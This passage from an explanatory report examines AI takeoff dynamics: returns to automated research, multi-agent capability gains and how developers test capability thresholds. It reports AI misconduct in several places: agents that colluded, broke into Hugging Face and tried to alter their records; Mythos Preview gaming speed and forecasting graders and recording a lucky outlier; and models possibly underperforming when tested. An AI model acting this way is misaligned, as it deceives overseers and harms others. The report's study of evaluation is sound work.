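With *r* at 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into about 58 months. Real software cannot improve without limit, so 58 months is the longest the model can apply, not a forecast. With *r* at 0.7, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

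Progress changes smoothly as *r* passes 1. The second doubling differs by less than a month between *r* = 0.95 and *r* = 1.05, which a monitor with noisy data could easily miss, yet progress eventually fades at the lower value and keeps accelerating at the higher one. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) examines how early an observer could tell acceleration from steady exponential growth, using a model in which improvements come one at a time and at random intervals.

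The same paper describes a mistaken projection from 1960, when von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of world population data. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The paper, written a month before that date, notes that the population is still finite. A curve can fit a long acceleration well without showing when the acceleration will end.

### Estimates of the returns to research

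In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) concluded that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. They estimated that *r*, which is above 1 when the feedback outweighs diminishing returns, was between 1 and 4. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use more recent central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. The uncertainty is large, and for two of the fields the 90 per cent interval extends below 1.

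Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI did all the research, *r* stayed at these levels and there were no other bottlenecks, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half. They assume that software's first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76 per cent as long as the one before.

That 76 per cent depends on both *r* and an estimate that doubling the research workforce more than doubles the rate of progress. This estimate is surprising because researchers often duplicate each other's work. If progress were only proportional to the workforce and *r* were unchanged, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months, which is still fast. So *r* determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it does so also depends on how much a larger workforce speeds up research.

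Chan and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses in the data. The data come from years when computing power was growing rapidly, so some gains credited to research may have come from better hardware, and *r* would be lower with hardware fixed. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise *r*. The number of researchers is uncertain too, because analysts often have to estimate it by counting authors on published papers.

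In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects to treating research as a single quantity, because no number of first-year students can match one outstanding researcher. His model separates efficiency, the amount of research AI produces per unit of computing power on tasks it can do, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. In this model, if only efficiency improves, the tasks left to humans limit progress, while if only capability improves, a fixed supply of automated labour is spread over more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration requires the returns on both to exceed 1, but it does not require AI to do every task.

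Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability, which leaves a wide margin, and 1.07 for efficiency, which leaves almost none. The efficiency figure compares two growth rates, with AI efficiency growing about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of 200,000 simulated combinations of plausible inputs. He warns that this is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to span the published evidence. The rate of efficiency progress mattered most. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth.

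### Computing power and other bottlenecks

Automated researchers still need computers for their experiments. If every research idea requires a large experiment, ten times as many researchers with the same computers will make little more progress. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) tested this with data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024. It found that extra research labour can hardly replace computing power at all if experiments must grow along with the largest models, but that the bottleneck is much weaker if researchers can learn enough from small experiments.

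More efficient software lets experiments use less compute, but it also enlarges the frontier models that the experiments have to imitate, so it does not necessarily remove the compute bottleneck. Chan and colleagues consider it an open question whether it would, noting that researchers can already predict some results from very small models. The bottleneck is the most serious objection to the runaway scenario because it would apply even if AI were better than humans at every part of the intellectual work.

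The time each cycle of the feedback loop takes also limits growth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that growth cannot become infinite by a fixed date unless this time shrinks towards zero. Large training runs now take three months or more. In the example with *r* at 1.5, the doubling time falls to three months after about 44 months. If each later doubling needed a new three-month run, the growth rate would level off at 16-fold a year. This limit would prevent infinite growth but could still allow a pace that would overwhelm most institutions.

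*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) estimates how much today's models would have to help with AI research for acceleration to sustain itself. By its rough calculation, Anthropic would meet the condition if replacing Claude Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.8 made its research 15 per cent more productive. A reported fourfold gain from AI, which the paper considers very likely too high, works out at only 9 per cent for a comparable step in capability, so the condition was probably not met over that period. A note from METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists several ways an acceleration could fizzle out, including data shortages and skills that do not carry over from AI research to other work. The note, which shares two authors with the paper, finds none of these convincing enough to rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

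### What a monitor could observe, and the record so far

If Christiano is right, anyone monitoring AI should see it earning a great deal of money, doing much of the work in some fields and causing visible accidents well before it is generally intelligent. On Yudkowsky's view, earlier systems could have modest effects until one crosses an important threshold, perhaps inside a company and out of public sight. He accepts that there will be warning signs but expects people to find them unremarkable or respond too slowly.

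Events up to late 2026 fit the continuous view better on the first point, because AI has become important to its own development before it can do all of it. Chan and colleagues report that AI's share of approved code at Anthropic rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80 per cent in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete. But an annual review could have missed almost all of the five-month rise in work done with only high-level supervision.

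Chan and colleagues describe an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, meant to take cybersecurity tests separately, coordinated with each other, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to alter the records of what they had done. Christiano's view implies that there will be failures of this kind, which people can see and study. Yudkowsky allowed for them too, so the incident does little to distinguish the two views, though the response to it may be more informative.

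Testing the feedback model requires different observations. If *r* is above 1 and AI does most of the research, software should improve at an increasing rate even if staff and computing power stay fixed. No developer has held those inputs fixed, so nobody has observed this directly. The length of tasks that AI can complete used to double about every seven months and has doubled about every three months since 2024. Capability indices and pretraining loss have also improved faster. The early part of a runaway process would look like this, but larger budgets could also produce it. Tadepalli uses an estimate that software accounts for only 46 per cent of the growth in task length.

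To separate these causes, an outside monitor needs figures that only developers have. Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains is how much AI speeds up AI research, but note that a company may not want to publish this if its competitors do not. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring reports on how much of the research AI does and how quickly algorithms become more efficient. They also ask how companies divide research spending between people, computing power for experiments and computing power to run AI researchers, because nobody can estimate *r* well without that breakdown.

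## How groups of agents gain ability, gradually or suddenly

When AI speeds up AI research, it leads to better models. A group of agents could also become more capable without any new model, if its members gain access to each other's skills or divide the work better. Anyone who tracks only new models would miss this improvement.

### Two routes to patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues describe two ways a network of agents could reach general intelligence. In the gradual route, developers add skills over time. They might add an agent that checks contracts, then one that designs circuits, and each addition lets the network complete a few more kinds of task. In the sudden route, the network already has the skills but uses them badly until somebody introduces a better orchestrator, the program or agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents. By choosing more suitable agents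 and tools for each part, the new orchestrator could enable the network to complete many new tasks at about the same time, although no individual agent has improved.

Tests of individual agents would detect the new skills in the first case but would detect nothing in the second. Tomašev and colleagues add that an automated process could introduce the orchestrator. The network may not need one if agents can find each other and borrow or buy the skills they lack.

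Either way, the agents have to be able to communicate. Two standards already help with this. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in 2024 for connecting AI to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol handles communication between agents. Tomašev and colleagues think the spread of such standards may matter as much as improvements in the agents themselves. Connecting every pair of 100 agents with custom software takes 4,950 connections, while with a shared protocol each agent needs only one interface.

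The pace also depends on how much it costs businesses to adopt agents. As with electricity, firms may have to reorganise before they see the benefits. While agents remain costly to integrate, the network stays sparse. If standards bring that cost close to zero, Tomašev and colleagues expect "hyper-adoption", in which the network becomes complex faster than anyone can build safeguards for it. Their argument here is qualitative, and they don't estimate how low the cost would have to fall.

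### A jump without a new model

The clearest example of a sudden gain from existing skills involves a single model, not a group. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games in which an AI must work out the rules and goal without instructions. Its score depends on how few actions the AI needs compared with people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with an adapter.

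The standard harness and the adapter use the same model. The standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model writes during a game. The adapter also keeps the model's internal reasoning from one request to the next, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work.

The two figures are each harness's best result, reached at maximum reasoning effort in the standard harness and at high effort with the adapter. The gap is just as clear at equal effort. Scores at maximum effort were 62.7 per cent in the standard harness and 98.6 per cent with the adapter, compared with 54.8 and 99.9 at high effort and 17.5 and 98.0 at low effort. Extra spending does not explain the jump, because the best adapter run cost about $19,000 and the best standard run about $26,000.

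OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the same effect in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. The official harness had discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI trains its models to keep their reasoning, so the harness had removed something they normally rely on.

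That limits what we can infer about groups from the example. Removing a handicap may bring a much larger gain than improving a harness that already works well. An orchestrator has a similar role to a harness, since it determines what information each agent has when it acts, but ARC Prize tested one model playing games, not a network of specialists. The result does show that a change in software alone can raise a frontier model's score on a demanding test from well below the maximum to almost perfect.

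### When a group does better than one agent

Experiments show that the way a group of agents is organised can greatly improve or worsen its performance. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with each model working as a single agent and in four kinds of group. In the simplest kind, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs. In the other three, an orchestrator directed the work, the agents debated as equals, or the group combined both methods. The single agents and the groups had the same prompts and tools, and each single agent got more steps so that its total budget matched the group's.

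| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Change with separate agents | Change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line work) | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | +57% | +81% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52% | −15% | −3% |
| PlanCraft (planning in Minecraft) | 57% | −70% | −50% |
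| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | −11% | −1% |

The table shows changes relative to the single agent. Across all tasks and kinds of group, the average change was −0.3 per cent, because very large gains and losses nearly cancelled out.

Kim and colleagues examined records of the work to find out why. A financial analysis divides naturally, so one agent could study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third its operations, before the orchestrator combined their findings. Making an object in Minecraft does not divide this way. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the object in three steps. The group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only the third agent did necessary work. The messages between them used up budget that the single agent could use for the task.

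Separate agents did poorly partly because the experiment combined their outputs without a vote or any check for errors. But this also shows how much a group can gain from reorganisation alone. On web research, separate agents succeeded about 21 per cent of the time and debating agents 35 per cent, with the same models and budget. The sudden route depends on improvements of this kind, though this example covers only one type of task.

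A smarter model in the orchestrator's position may not be enough. On the web research tasks, Kim and colleagues mixed strong and weak models from the same company. For all three companies, groups with strong workers did better than groups with a strong orchestrator. This comparison only tested better models following the old method of orchestration, so a new method could still have a larger effect.

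Kim and colleagues also estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45 per cent of tasks. The table shows a tendency at most. An orchestrator made results worse on Terminal-Bench, where single agents scored well below that level, and debating groups gained 6 per cent on WorkBench, where single agents scored well above it. The statistical term behind the estimate also loses significance in a stricter analysis that accounts for the small number of task sets, only six. Groups plausibly help less as single agents approach the top of a test, but there is no good evidence of a sharp limit at 45 per cent.

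### What happens as groups grow

Most of these groups had no more than four agents. When Kim and colleagues tested groups of up to nine, Gemini 2.0 Flash agents did best in groups of seven, while debating groups of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked at a smaller size. Communication grew faster than group size. A single agent took about 7 turns to finish a task, and the fitted curve predicts 157 turns for ten agents.

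Qian, Xie and colleagues had already tested much larger groups in *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2024). They connected copies of GPT-3.5 in networks of 1 to 64 positions. An agent in each position improved a piece of work, and another agent on each link criticised it before passing it on, so the densest network had over a thousand agents. The average quality of the work rose slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. Most networks stopped improving at around a hundred agents. This S-shaped curve is less abrupt than it sounds, because each step along its horizontal axis doubles the number of positions.

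Groups of current models can perform better when they have more agents. In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) gave groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents six hours to rebuild five large programs from scratch without internet access. The groups had no orchestrator. Each agent chose a piece of work, announced it to the others, tested the result and merged it into the shared code. The rebuilt programs passed an average of 19.3 per cent of tests with one agent, 20.7 with eight, 26.5 with 32 and 28.8 with 128.

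Each doubling of the group therefore added about half a point up to eight agents, about three points from eight to 32, and about one point beyond that. This resembles the S-shape of 2024, though four group sizes are too few to establish it. On one of the programs, the document converter pandoc, the researchers tested up to 1,024 agents. The pass rate was 33.9 per cent with one agent, 50.9 with 128 and 55.1 with 1,024, so the last eightfold increase added only about four points.

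As the groups grew, the way the agents cooperated changed more visibly than their scores. In groups of eight, they agreed on how their parts would fit together. In groups of 128, they began to choose reviewers with relevant experience, and among 1,024 agents, several specialised in merging other agents' code. Their instructions were the same at every size, so new forms of organisation can evidently appear as a group grows, but in this case performance did not jump when they appeared.

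A larger group can also complete more tasks without being able to do harder ones. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), groups of ten o3-mini agents completed 103 tasks on average and groups of twenty completed 187, which is slightly fewer per agent.

### Separating teamwork from extra computing power

Zhan and colleagues gave every group the same time but not the same computing power, so 1,024 agents could use roughly a thousand times as much as one. Some of the improvement might have come from making many attempts at the problem, which would not have required the agents to cooperate.

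Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, checked for this problem in nine published studies. A group had beaten a single attempt by one agent in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared when the agent could make several attempts and combine the answers. In one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, single attempts were right 67.0 per cent of the time and debates among five agents 71.5 per cent. But a simple vote among the five agents before they debated was right 74.7 per cent of the time, so the debate made the result worse while using more computing power.

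*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison by giving teams and independent agents the same total working time. The 12 tasks included speeding up software, writing formal proofs and exploiting a weakness in a browser. An automatic scorer picked the best solution. On one machine learning task, teams of ten scored 79.0 on average, compared with 69.1 for the best of ten independent agents. Teams of ten outscored the best of ten independent agents on eight of the 12 tasks, so cooperation itself improved the results on those tasks.

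Larger teams lost the advantage. Teams of 100 scored lower than teams of 64 on all four tasks where the researchers tried them. Ten separate teams of ten beat one team of 100 by 8 to 30 per cent, and on two tasks the team of 100 did worse than the best of 100 agents working alone. Wang and colleagues attribute this to copying, which spreads a good idea quickly in a small team but can make a large one settle on a single approach. Agents shared their results on a forum, and in one run six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's solution within ten minutes.

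This reversal is weaker evidence than the success of the small teams, because the researchers ran each large team size only one to five times. In the largest teams, the forum's index also listed only the newest and unread posts, which may have limited their performance. If so, a better forum could suddenly make a team of 100 useful. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an orchestrator, the teams did worse on all three tasks with reported results, partly because workers had to wait for instructions.

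The difference in tasks helps reconcile the two large experiments. A program such as pandoc has many parts that agents can write at the same time, and every finished part raises the score. In Wang and colleagues' tasks, only the best solution counts, so a hundred agents working on the same idea add little. Network size alone is therefore a poor predictor of what a network can do.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a statistical measure called effective team size to express how much agents duplicate each other. It is the number of fully independent agents that would provide as much varied evidence as the real team. For *N* agents whose answers have a correlation of *ρ*, the effective size is *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*). With a correlation of 0.5, ten agents count as 1.8 and thirty as 1.9, and the effective size stays below 2 however many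 agents join.

In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiments, thirty debating agents had an effective size of about 1.2 on difficult exam questions and 1.8 on mathematics. When each agent reconsidered its own answer without seeing the others', the effective size on mathematics rose to about 6. Most of the models were small, and varied answers are not necessarily good. But the researchers could predict the ceiling for thirty agents from groups of up to five, and only mixing models from different developers raised it.

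That finding bears on patchwork AGI, which depends on agents with complementary skills. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows mathematically that communication can add information if each agent starts with a different part of it, but not if they all start with the same information. His example amounts to three agents who each know the result of a different coin toss and have to decide together whether the number of heads is odd. One or two agents can only guess, but three can be certain, so the group's accuracy jumps from 50 to 100 per cent when the third agent joins.

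Real agents may fail to use such an opportunity. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also gave agents different parts of the evidence for questions with four possible answers. After debating, the agents did worse than random guessing and worse than agents that had received irrelevant messages. The experiment used one openly available model, so stronger models may do better.

### Links between agents, and a possible threshold

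If a network's capability depends on which agents can reach each other, it might change suddenly as links accumulate. A standard mathematical model illustrates how, though it does not describe any real network of agents.

Suppose a very large number of agents form links in pairs at random, with an average of *c* links each. Let *S* be the share of agents in the largest connected group, in which every agent can reach every other through a chain of links. An agent is outside this group only if none of its links leads into it, which has probability e^(−*cS*), so *S* satisfies *S* = 1 − e^(−*cS*).

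When agents have fewer than one link each on average, the largest group contains almost none of the network. Its share rises to about 18 per cent of agents at an average of 1.1 links, 58 per cent at 1.5 and 80 per cent at 2. This is because a chain of links soon ends if each agent leads to fewer than one new agent on average, but can run through much of the network if each leads to more than one.

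If the number of links grows by 10 per cent a month while the number of agents stays the same, the average agent goes from one link to two in a little over seven months. Over that time the largest group grows from almost nothing to 80 per cent of the network, reaching 18 per cent in the first month. Even this rise is continuous, though fast. An observer who counted only links would see the same steady growth as before.

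However, connecting agents does not necessarily make the group more capable. A link lets one agent send a message to another, but the recipient may not use it. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) describes a "parallel monologue" in which agents write fluent posts but cannot sustain a discussion among several participants. Connecting agents with the same skills and information may also add little, as the debate experiments found. Real networks also do not form at random. An orchestrator with access to every agent connects them all at once, skipping the stages of the model.

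A closer test would measure whether agents solve problems as their links increase. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Absorbing State Phase Transitions in Multi-Agent Search*, worked out when adding links should produce a threshold. In their model, agents search for an answer by building up hypotheses. Each wrong hypothesis branches into new ones, while reports from other agents help to eliminate them. Suppose that every wrong hypothesis splits in two each round, and each neighbour's report has a 10 per cent chance of eliminating it. Wrong hypotheses then keep multiplying if each agent has six neighbours, but die out if it has seven. If the number of rounds is limited, the agents' success still changes smoothly as neighbours are added.

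Zheng and colleagues then ran the search with 40 agents on three kinds of problem, including finding a fault in aircraft software and identifying a physical law. Agents that followed fixed rules behaved much as the theory predicted, but language models only partly matched it. Some did not communicate with their neighbours, and others did what most others were doing or chose strategies that helped themselves more than the group.

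Researchers have also looked for thresholds in how agents reach agreement. In *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, De Nobili (2026) arranged small models in a grid where each could see its four neighbours' answers, and found gradual changes that came mostly from the models' own biases. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) re-examines results in which groups of Llama 3 agents could reach consensus only up to about 50 members, while more capable models could do so up to at least about 1,000. It attributes this limit to how well an agent can recognise a slight majority in a long list of opinions. A better model could therefore allow much larger groups to agree, but agreeing on an answer is much easier than finding a correct one. No experiment has yet shown a network of language-model agents becoming sharply better at solving problems at a critical number of links, as the random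 network would suggest.

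## Testing whether a fixed capability threshold has been crossed

A developer running a threshold test has to define the capability level, choose tasks that stand in for it, and get the model to do its best on them. It also has to leave a safety margin and decide how often to test. A mistake in any of these steps can make a dangerous model look safe.

### How a threshold test works

OpenAI defines its "High" threshold for cyberattacks by what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind defines its threshold by consequences, so a model meets it if it helps attackers enough to cause additional severe harm. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, point out that a model can meet OpenAI's threshold without meeting Google DeepMind's.

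A threshold's wording can also fail to match what the developer means. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that "significantly help" attackers, such as moderately resourced teams with expert support, to make new kinds of biological weapon. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview acknowledges that on a very literal reading many models already qualify, because they make such people more productive. Anthropic means help closer to constant access to a world-leading expert, and expects to revise the wording.

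Anterola and colleagues would derive threshold levels from expected harm. They calculate this by multiplying the number of attacks attempted each year by the chance that one succeeds and the damage a successful attack does. Comparing the result with and without AI shows how much harm a model adds. However, the inputs are hard to estimate. All their dollar figures for cyberattacks scale with an estimate that cybercrime now does about $500 billion of damage a year (90 per cent interval $100 billion to $1 trillion), and many other inputs are their own judgements. For biology, they conclude that the evidence is too thin to set a number.

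Evaluators can't let a model take part in a real attack, so they use proxy tasks. For biological weapons, Anthropic's tasks include questions about virology and trials in which biologists write laboratory protocols with the model's help. Anterola and colleagues note that such tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, and that few measure the practical work that follows, which is currently the greater obstacle. A high score may therefore overstate the danger a model poses.

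A low score may understate a model's capability if the evaluator has not drawn out its best performance. Anthropic ran its automated biology tests on several snapshots of Mythos Preview, including a version without safeguards that would not refuse. It supplied tools, rewrote prompts after failures and reported the highest score. The harness can matter as much here as it did for the ARC-AGI-3 games. On a code-optimization task, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speedup in the standard harness and a 427-fold speedup in an experimental one. Anthropic treats a 200-fold speedup as equivalent to eight hours of human work and a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40, so changing the harness moved the same model from below the eight-hour mark to well above the 40-hour mark.

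A developer that tests less often needs a larger safety margin. Suppose that safeguards become necessary at 100 on some scale and that ability rises by 4 points a month. The developer tests every three months, each round of testing takes a month, and new safeguards take two more. In the worst case, models pass the trigger level just after a round begins, and the safeguards are ready six months later. Ability rises by 24 points in that time, so the trigger must be set at 76. If the tests also underestimate ability by 5 points, the trigger should be a reading of 71. If ability then starts to rise by 8 points a month, the trigger falls to 47, so a margin that was once large enough can become too small even if the tests stay the same.

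In practice, developers are rarely this explicit. Anthropic wants its threshold for automated AI research to trigger early in a feedback loop, before progress becomes extremely fast, but does not say how large that margin should be. Nine of 12 published safety policies had rules on how often to evaluate models, according to a METR review cited by Anterola and colleagues. Testing only before a public release can also be too late, because a model that speeds up AI research does so from its first day of internal use. Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview widely on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the card appeared. Anthropic held a 24-hour review before that date, but it covered whether the model would behave safely, not how much it could speed up research.

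### What a rule-out test can show

Many threshold tests are rule-out tests, in which the evaluator picks a task that any model above the threshold should be able to do. A model that fails is below the threshold, provided that the evaluator elicited its best performance, but a model that passes may still be below it. Similarly, a competent accountant must be able to add, but most people who can add are not competent accountants.

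Rule-out tests are cheaper and safer than demonstrating the dangerous ability itself, but they stop being informative once models pass them. The table shows results from Anthropic's tests of AI research skills, with the human working time Anthropic considers equivalent to each level.

| Task | Level set in advance | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a piece of code | 300× (40 hours) | 252× | 190× | 399× |
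| Speeding up language-model training | 4× (4–8 hours) | 17× | 34× | 52× |
| Training a four-legged robot (score) | 12 (4 hours) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
| Forecasting a time series (error, lower is better) | 5.3 (40 hours) | 5.7 | 5.8 | 4.6 |
| Writing a compiler (tests passed) | 90% (40 hours) | 69% | 66% | 77% |

Mythos Preview scored below the threshold only on the compiler task. On language-model training, it achieved an average speed-up of 51.91 times, against a threshold of 4. Opus 4.5 had already exceeded that threshold fourfold, so this test could no longer be used to rule out the capability well before Mythos Preview. Anthropic accepts that the suite no longer shows that its models fall short, and did not use the results in its decision.

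The decision rested on judgement instead. Anthropic surveyed 18 employees. One thought that Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its harness. The company suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not do so. Its main stated reason for a "no" was daily experience. The official responsible for its safety policy spoke to employees, watched how research was going and concluded that the model did not seem close to replacing senior researchers.

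The card supports this with examples of poor work. In one, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly on unchanged code, to try to get a lucky measurement, and recorded an outlier as a new best result. Such failures are good evidence that the model lacked a researcher's judgement, but weaker evidence that it could not greatly speed up research in some narrower way. Anthropic considers such a speed-up unlikely but does not rule it out. Anthropic decided that the model had not crossed the threshold, with less confidence than for any earlier model. The decision may well have been right, but outsiders can't repeat it as they could a test, and a "yes" would have burdened the company that made it. Anthropic also examined whether its models were improving faster than before, which is a threshold on the rate of progress instead of the level of capability.

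### Testing as a lower bound on danger

*Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) presents a mathematical model of how tests fall behind AI capabilities. It places all dangers on one scale, from mild to severe. The sensitivity of the available tests at each level determines how likely they are to detect a danger of that severity. The evaluator's estimate is the highest level that any test detects. Because the model assumes that tests never report a danger that is absent, this estimate is a lower bound on the AI system's true level.

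If the tests have a constant sensitivity of *k* per level and the true level is *d* levels above a threshold, the chance that they detect nothing between the two is e^(−*kd*), and the estimate settles at an average of 1/*k* levels below the true level. If the sensitivity varies, *kd* in the formula is replaced by the integral of the sensitivity over that interval.

In Bova and colleagues' illustration, danger is measured on a scale from 0 to 10 and rises by one level per time step, with the threshold at 5. They compare good tests with weak ones, and their results correspond to a sensitivity of 2 for the good tests and 0.5 for the weak ones. Weak tests at every level have an 8 per cent chance of not detecting the crossing by level 10. When they do detect it, the average delay is 1.5 steps, compared with 0.5 for the good tests.

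Evaluators are more likely to miss a crossing if they have few tests for severe dangers. Suppose the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6. The chance of missing the crossing is then e^(−(0.5 × 1 + 0.1 × 4)), or 41 per cent, with the weak tests, and 9 per cent with the good ones. Yet the average delay for the weak tests falls from 1.5 steps to 1.27, because it counts only detected crossings. A monitor who judged the testing programme by its recorded delays would therefore wrongly conclude that it had improved. If the threshold lies above level 6, the chance of a miss exceeds 80 per cent with either set of tests.

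Bova and colleagues describe several reasons why estimates of danger lag behind reality. Competing developers allow little time for testing, which most affects the tests for severe dangers because they take longest to build. If companies release a few much stronger models instead of many slightly stronger ones, evaluators have fewer intermediate models to test and may find that the danger has already passed the threshold. Models may also underperform when they detect that they are being tested, and staff working to a deadline may dismiss an early warning as a false alarm. When funding for new tests runs out, measured danger stops rising, which outsiders can't easily distinguish from a real slowdown.

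Under the model, evaluators who test only near the currently estimated level will aim too low, because the estimate is already too low and the error grows each round. If they test only at a distant threshold, they will see no trend towards it and may conclude that they have plenty of time. Bova and colleagues therefore recommend dividing each period's testing budget between tests near the frontier and tests for more severe dangers. In their illustration, tests just above the threshold matter as much as tests at it, because they can still catch AI models that crossed the threshold undetected. Evaluators who start late must build the same tests in less time and with less idea of which capability levels to target.

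This advice is more reliable than any particular probability from the model because, as the model's creators acknowledge, nobody knows how to measure the sensitivity of real tests. The Mythos Preview results also contradict two of the model's assumptions. One is that tests never give false positives. In the language-model training task, Mythos Preview moved the computation outside the part of the program that the test timed, and in the forecasting task it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded such attempts after checking the records, but an evaluator who looked only at scores would have credited Mythos Preview with skills it had not shown. The other assumption is that dangers always fit on one scale. Mythos Preview did better than Opus 4.6 on two long virology tasks but worse on a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders.

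### Results close to the line

In Anthropic's biology "uplift" trials, some participants work with the AI and others without it, and graders compare their protocols. Anthropic decided in advance to treat scores twice as high with the AI as a warning signal. According to Anterola and colleagues, the ratio was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, just short of the threshold. The next model, Opus 4.6, was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and participants who used it made more critical errors.

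Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, and the groups were small, so both the approach to 2.0 and the drop after it could be noise. As a rough calculation, suppose each group has ten people, whose scores have a standard deviation of 30 per cent of the group's average. A measured ratio of 1.97 would then have a 95 per cent interval from about 1.5 to 2.5. No one could tell 1.82, 1.97 and 2.0 apart with such a trial. Anterola and colleagues suggest that the drop could also have occurred because Opus 4.6 recognised the trial and held back.

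The trial for Mythos Preview used a different signal. Biologists with doctorates but no weapons background had up to 16 hours to write a protocol for producing a known virus, and graders checked 18 points where a mistake would ruin the procedure. Anthropic would have considered an average of fewer than 1.8 such mistakes notable. The averages were 5.6 with Opus 4.5 (10 participants), 6.6 with Opus 4.6 (10) and 4.3 with Mythos Preview (12). Participants with Opus 4.5 could spread their hours over four days and the others over three, which may account for some of the difference. Mythos Preview clearly didn't meet the new signal, but an outsider can't tell how far it was from the old one, because the old signal was a ratio of scores and the new one is a count of mistakes.

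One remedy is to decide beforehand how to treat an uncertain result, for instance by counting a threshold as crossed unless the whole confidence interval lies below it. Developers have sometimes taken a similar approach. Anthropic provisionally treated Opus 4 as having crossed its lower threshold for biological weapons, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5 although it had no definitive evidence. The drawback is that some models will have unnecessary safeguards.

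### AGI as the threshold

The contract between Microsoft and OpenAI used AGI as a threshold, and large sums depended on whether OpenAI had reached it. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide this, and Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft worried about a premature declaration. Under the agreement OpenAI (2025) announced that month, Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue would end once a new expert panel had verified OpenAI's declaration of AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first, and its exclusive rights to the technology would also last only until AGI.

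OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early finding and Microsoft from a late one. Most safety thresholds give the developer a reason to prefer a late finding, because a developer that reports a crossing has to pay for safeguards or delay a release. The final decision moved from OpenAI to the panel, but the announcement didn't specify a test for the panel to apply.

Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products already had a fixed end date, 2032, and covered models developed after AGI. In February 2026 the companies stated that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for establishing it were unchanged, as Willison records. In April Microsoft and OpenAI announced new terms that replaced the AGI trigger with fixed dates. The licence still runs through 2032 but is now non-exclusive, and OpenAI's total payments are capped. The companies gave flexibility and predictability as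 their reasons, so the vagueness of AGI may not have been the deciding factor. But both sides can plan around a date more easily than around a panel's verdict.

Five months after that, on 3 September 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, declared on X that AGI had arrived. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Huang credited Astra, which was trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's processors. According to TechSpot (2026), Huang had made the same declaration earlier that year, citing the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw. Both executives' companies sell products that benefit from the claim.

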